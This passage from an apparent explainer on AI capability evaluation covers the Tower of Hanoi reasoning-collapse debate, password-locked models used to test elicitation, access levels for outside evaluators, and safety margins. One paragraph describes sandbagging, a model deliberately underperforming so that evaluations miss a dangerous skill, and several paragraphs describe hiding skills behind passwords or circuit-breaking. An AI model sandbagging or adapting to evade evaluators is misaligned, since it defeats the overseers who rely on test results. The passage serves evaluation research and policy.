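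| The model passes easier versions in the same set-up, and its failures are wrong decisions, not cut-off files, refusals or grading errors | The set-up was faulty |
| Several teams fail with prompts and scaffolds they developed separately | One team missed the right approach |
| Fine-tuning on similar tasks doesn't help | The model has the skill but doesn't use it |

The last row needs its own check, since fine-tuning can fail because of a bad setting or poor examples. The evaluator should show that the same training procedure works on another skill. She should also make sure that the task has a solution, a point that mattered in a well-known dispute.

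### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which newspapers soon covered. They tested models that reason at length before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles that can be enlarged step by step. They reported a "complete accuracy collapse" beyond a certain size, and suggested that current methods may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". The models are now old, but the argument about what their failures meant is still useful.

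Most of the argument concerned the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of $N$ disks sits on one of three pegs, and the player has to move it to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^N-1$ moves. The models had to write out every move without running code, in at most 64,000 tokens, and a single wrong move made the whole answer wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

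The same month, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that long solutions may not fit into the tokens allowed. He counted about 10 tokens per move, so writing the solution once takes roughly $10(2^N-1)$ tokens:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens to write the solution once | Times it fits into 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 206 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 25 |
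| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 6 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0 |

So the models could not have solved the puzzle with 13 disks under the limit, and with 12 they had little room for reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the models were already failing at eight disks, where they had room to write the solution 25 times.

In the first version, Lawsen had put the limit much lower, assuming that a model would write out the whole list of moves so far at every step. Under that assumption, even seven disks wouldn't fit. Accuracy fell close to that point, so the token limit looked like a complete explanation. Readers pointed out that models don't rewrite the list at every step, and Lawsen corrected the calculation, along with a mistake in the number of tokens per move. In the corrected version, Lawsen acknowledges that accuracy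 collapses well before the limit.

Lawsen then argued that the models were stopping by choice. In one replication, a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". If most failures happened this way, the test had measured the models' tendency to abbreviate. But abbreviating a list need not make the listed moves wrong, and Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves early on, typically around move 40 or 50 of the 255 for eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the single-answer test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models, and no answer was cut off.

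Asking for a few moves at a time is a more direct test, because it keeps every answer short. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro this way in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. This is good evidence against answer length as the main cause. An accumulation of small mistakes could still explain the failures, since solving eight disks meant getting 255 moves right in a row.

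### Small mistakes or a collapse of reasoning?

With eight disks, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 18.2% of the time. If each move was equally likely to be right, its accuracy per move was about 99.3%. Nine disks take 511 moves, so the same accuracy would give a success rate of about 3% and a 43% chance that 25 attempts would all fail. R1 failed at nine disks, but a model with a constant error rate per move could easily have failed too.

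In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) take an abrupt fall in success as problems get harder as a sign that a model is matching patterns. They expect a model that really follows an algorithm to decline gradually. But their formula for the Tower of Hanoi counts against this. It calculates the chance of success by raising the accuracy per step to the power of the number of steps. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of steps, so success falls sharply even if the model's method never changes.

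A steady error rate is too simple to explain everything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks, yet got past move 100 with ten. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose instead that small errors build up in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, until they are large enough to produce a wrong token. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate $r$ and a number of directions in which errors can go. With two directions, the chance of getting $c$ steps right simplifies to

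$$a = 1-e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

If $r$ is 1/40,000, for example, accuracy is 98% at 100 steps, 63% at 200 and 22% at 400.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the full formula on eight tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for the first $c$ moves of a ten-disk solution. They labelled the disks in random order, so that a memorised solution wouldn't work, and told the models exactly how to choose each disk. Accuracy still fell as $c$ grew, and the fall matched the formula. On ordinary addition, the formula didn't fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results at all, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the prompt told it to use one method, the formula fitted again.

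A good fit shows that the curve can be explained without assuming a point at which reasoning breaks down. It doesn't prove that the explanation is right, since other causes could produce a similar curve.

Both sides found that giving the models the algorithm doesn't prevent the fall in accuracy. Shojaee and colleagues had expected it to help, because carrying out a method should take less work than finding one, and they concluded that the models are poor at following logical steps. Raju and Netrapalli took the same result to mean that the models can fail even when the task doesn't require reasoning. Both sides agree that the difficulty lies in carrying out the steps, but they disagree about whether 99% accuracy on each of several hundred steps counts as a failure of reasoning.

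Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one, in under 5,000 tokens, whereas the full list of moves would have taken about 330,000. He ran too few trials to give reliable rates. Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for this puzzle are probably in the training data, and compare the request to a student's asking to use software for the integrals in a mathematics exam. They are right that the program is weak evidence of careful step-by-step work. But it does show that these models can give a correct method for 15 disks, despite the failures.

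### Unsolvable puzzles and later systems

In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. Shojaee and colleagues gave the larger groups a boat that held three. Lawsen pointed out that the puzzle then has no solution for six or more pairs, so some of the models' scores of zero were on puzzles that could not be solved.

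Shojaee and colleagues now report results only for smaller groups. They note that most models already failed with three pairs and a boat for two, which has an 11-move solution, so that part of their claim about what models cannot do still holds for those models. It doesn't hold for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found had little trouble with a boat for two. Gemini also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but these need only a simple repeated pattern: two pairs cross and one pair rows back, until everyone is across after 197 trips. Four or five pairs with a boat for three were much harder. A puzzle's size can therefore be a poor guide to its difficulty, and failure at one size doesn't imply failure at every larger one.

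Models from late 2025 still had limits of this kind, though stronger models have come out since. Utsho and colleagues tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and others on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. They report that performance dropped sharply beyond a certain size, which varied with the puzzle.

A different scaffold overcame the limit on the Tower of Hanoi. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that splits the work into single steps and has several copies of a model vote on each one. It completed over a million steps without a mistake, about as many as 20 disks require. Voting greatly reduces mistakes if the copies' errors are independent. If each copy is right 99% of the time, one copy alone would make about 10,000 mistakes in a million steps. With a majority vote of nine copies on every step, the chance of even one mistake in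 the run is about 1.3%.

MAKER's success is a result of the whole system, because the scaffold splits the task and counts the votes. The original results from Shojaee and colleagues are still good evidence for a narrower claim, that the models they tested could not reliably write out the moves for eight or more disks in a single answer without tools. Lawsen's token limit doesn't account for that failure. The results are much weaker evidence of a barrier in reasoning, which neither side tested by fine-tuning a model on the puzzle.

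### Abilities hidden behind a password

The 80% in the earlier calculation was invented. To measure how often elicitation finds an ability that a model has, researchers need models whose abilities they already know. For *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to use a skill only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to bring the skill back without using the password.

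If a locked model scores $L$, the same model with the password scores $P$, and the model after elicitation scores $E$, the share of the hidden ability recovered is

$$\frac{E-L}{P-L}$$

For example, if a model scores 20% when locked, 70% with the password and 60% after elicitation, then elicitation has recovered 80% of the hidden performance. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover all of it. Training on one skill could also unlock others, even those behind a different password. When they could only grade the model's attempts, reinforcement learning, which rewards successful ones, often worked but was less dependable.

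*The Elicitation Game* (2025) tested ordinary password-locked models alongside models designed to make the hidden skill harder to recover. The second kind was trained with a method based on circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal states when it starts to use the hidden skill. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability from both kinds of model, but steering, which means adjusting a model's internal states while it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability from the circuit-broken models. An evaluator who relied on prompts would have found the ability on the multiple-choice test but wrongly reported that the circuit-broken models couldn't program. She could not assume that a detection rate measured on one task would hold on another.

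Rates measured this way may be too high for ordinary models. A locked model has lost the use of one complete skill through a little recent training, so a little more may easily restore it. A skill that a model has never been trained to use might exist only in pieces, or need a tool that nobody has built. Researchers who lock a skill also have good demonstrations of it, which an evaluator looking for an ability beyond that of human experts would lack. On the other hand, most ordinary models haven't been trained to resist elicitation, so the circuit-broken models may be harder to unlock than the models evaluators normally test.

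A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from 2024, mentions the concern that somebody might manipulate a future system to fail particular tests. Most of the usual evidence that a model cannot do something would then be worthless, because the success curve would still be flat, several teams would still fail independently, and the mistakes in the transcripts would still look genuine. Fine-tuning is more useful, because training on correct answers pushes the model towards using the skill whatever its reason for not using it. Both studies of locked models support this, but they tested a fixed habit that researchers had built in, and a model that adapted to the evaluator's methods could be harder to catch.

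### Reporting that a model is below a danger threshold

When a company says that a model falls below a danger threshold, other people's safety may depend on that claim. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, companies should test their most capable models with state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of under-elicitation and of deception by the model during tests. They should match their elicitation effort to what people who might misuse the model could realistically manage, and test the model with tools that match those it will have in use.

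Company policies have asked for similar things. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to show that researchers with resources like a realistic attacker's couldn't get useful results, and to test models without the safety training that might mask a skill. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for the best available scaffolds and a model variant that rarely refuses. These policies rightly start by specifying whose effort the test should represent, but they leave evaluators to judge when they have searched enough for ways to draw out a skill.

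Outside evaluators can check such a denial only if the company gives them enough access. The EU code calls for "appropriate" access, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels to make that more definite:

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Information they receive | When it might be suitable |
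|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the output | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also see some internals, such as token probabilities | Substantial | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Examine all the internals and fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or when release depends on the result |

At AL1, an evaluator can do a good deal if the company supplies a version of the model without refusals or filters, but she can't fine-tune it. On the programming task in *The Elicitation Game*, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. A failure at AL1 is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill. If the decision to release the model depends on that claim, Charnock and colleagues' criteria point to AL3. It also helps to know which scaffold the company used and what it scored, because the evaluator can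 then tell if her own set-up is doing much worse.

Companies have reasons to limit evaluators' access to their models. Charnock and colleagues note that token probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, that an evaluator could leak or misuse a version without safeguards, and that supervising outsiders takes staff time. They think companies can handle most of these problems as other industries do, with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, activity logs, and rooms where evaluators can read documents but not remove them. Companies can also provide an interface that lets evaluators run some tests on a model's internals without getting its parameters. Some of the more advanced privacy tools are not yet efficient enough for large models.

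Time is often the tightest limit on an evaluation. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and Apollo, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Under UK AISI's 2024 scheme, a few days is enough only for the lightest tier of testing, which is automated and gives low confidence that the evaluators have found the most a model can do. The next tier, which tailors elicitation to the model, takes one to two weeks, and the most thorough takes several weeks. Better software may have shortened these times since.

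UK AISI moves to a higher tier of its scheme when a lower one produces something worrying. This saves effort, but if the first tier misses a dangerous ability, the later tiers may never be used to look for it. If the automated tests catch 60% of dangerous abilities, the whole scheme can't catch more than 60%, however good the later tiers are. UK AISI lists this as an open question, and says it has "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach the most that a motivated user could achieve.

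### Safety margins

Since a measured score may be too low, a company can act before the score reaches the level it considers dangerous. The gap between the score at which it acts and the dangerous level is called a safety margin. Suppose a model would be dangerous if it could complete 50% of a set of attack tasks, and the company expects outsiders to add up to 15 percentage points within a year by improving prompts and scaffolds. The company should then treat a score of 35% as dangerous. The EU code asks for margins that allow for both under-elicitation and improvements in capability after the assessment.

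To set a margin, a company can run its older models with today's scaffolds and see how much their scores have risen since it first tested them. It can also lock a skill in one of its models and measure how much of that skill a separate team recovers.

A margin in percentage points works only if improvements come gradually. No reasonable margin would have covered the 90 points that the ledger model gained from written working and a code tool. The company needs to check directly for missing tools and use the margin for smaller improvements that it can't foresee.

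Some would say that all this misses the point, because nobody can ever rule out under-elicitation. There is always another prompt to try. That is true of the claim that a model can't do something under any conditions, and an evaluator shouldn't make that claim. But a decision about releasing a model usually depends on what particular people could do with it, at what cost, and those conditions have limits. For the criminal group that wants fake invoices, a report might say:

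> Four engineers spent six weeks on elicitation. They used a version of the model that doesn't refuse and fine-tuned it on 500 examples. Each attempt could cost up to $200. On 60 new cases, their best set-up never produced invoices that passed the audit.

If the cases are independent, this set-up's true success rate is probably below 5%. If the engineers also had more skill, time and access than the group will have, the group probably won't do better. The report is much weaker evidence about what a government with a hundred engineers could do, and should not be used to judge that.

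The argument is weaker when many people will try. If 10,000 hobbyists each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a prompt that the engineers missed, somebody is almost certain to find it, and everyone else can copy it. For a public model, the evaluator has to consider what all of its users together could find.

The claim should also state when the model needs to be tested again. UK AISI suggests retesting when a developer connects new tools to a model, allows it a longer context or lets customers fine-tune it, and when outsiders discover better elicitation methods. A company that runs the model on its own servers can respond to a bad result by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model. Once it has published the parameters, it can do neither, so its claim has to hold even for methods that nobody has invented yet and needs a much wider safety margin.
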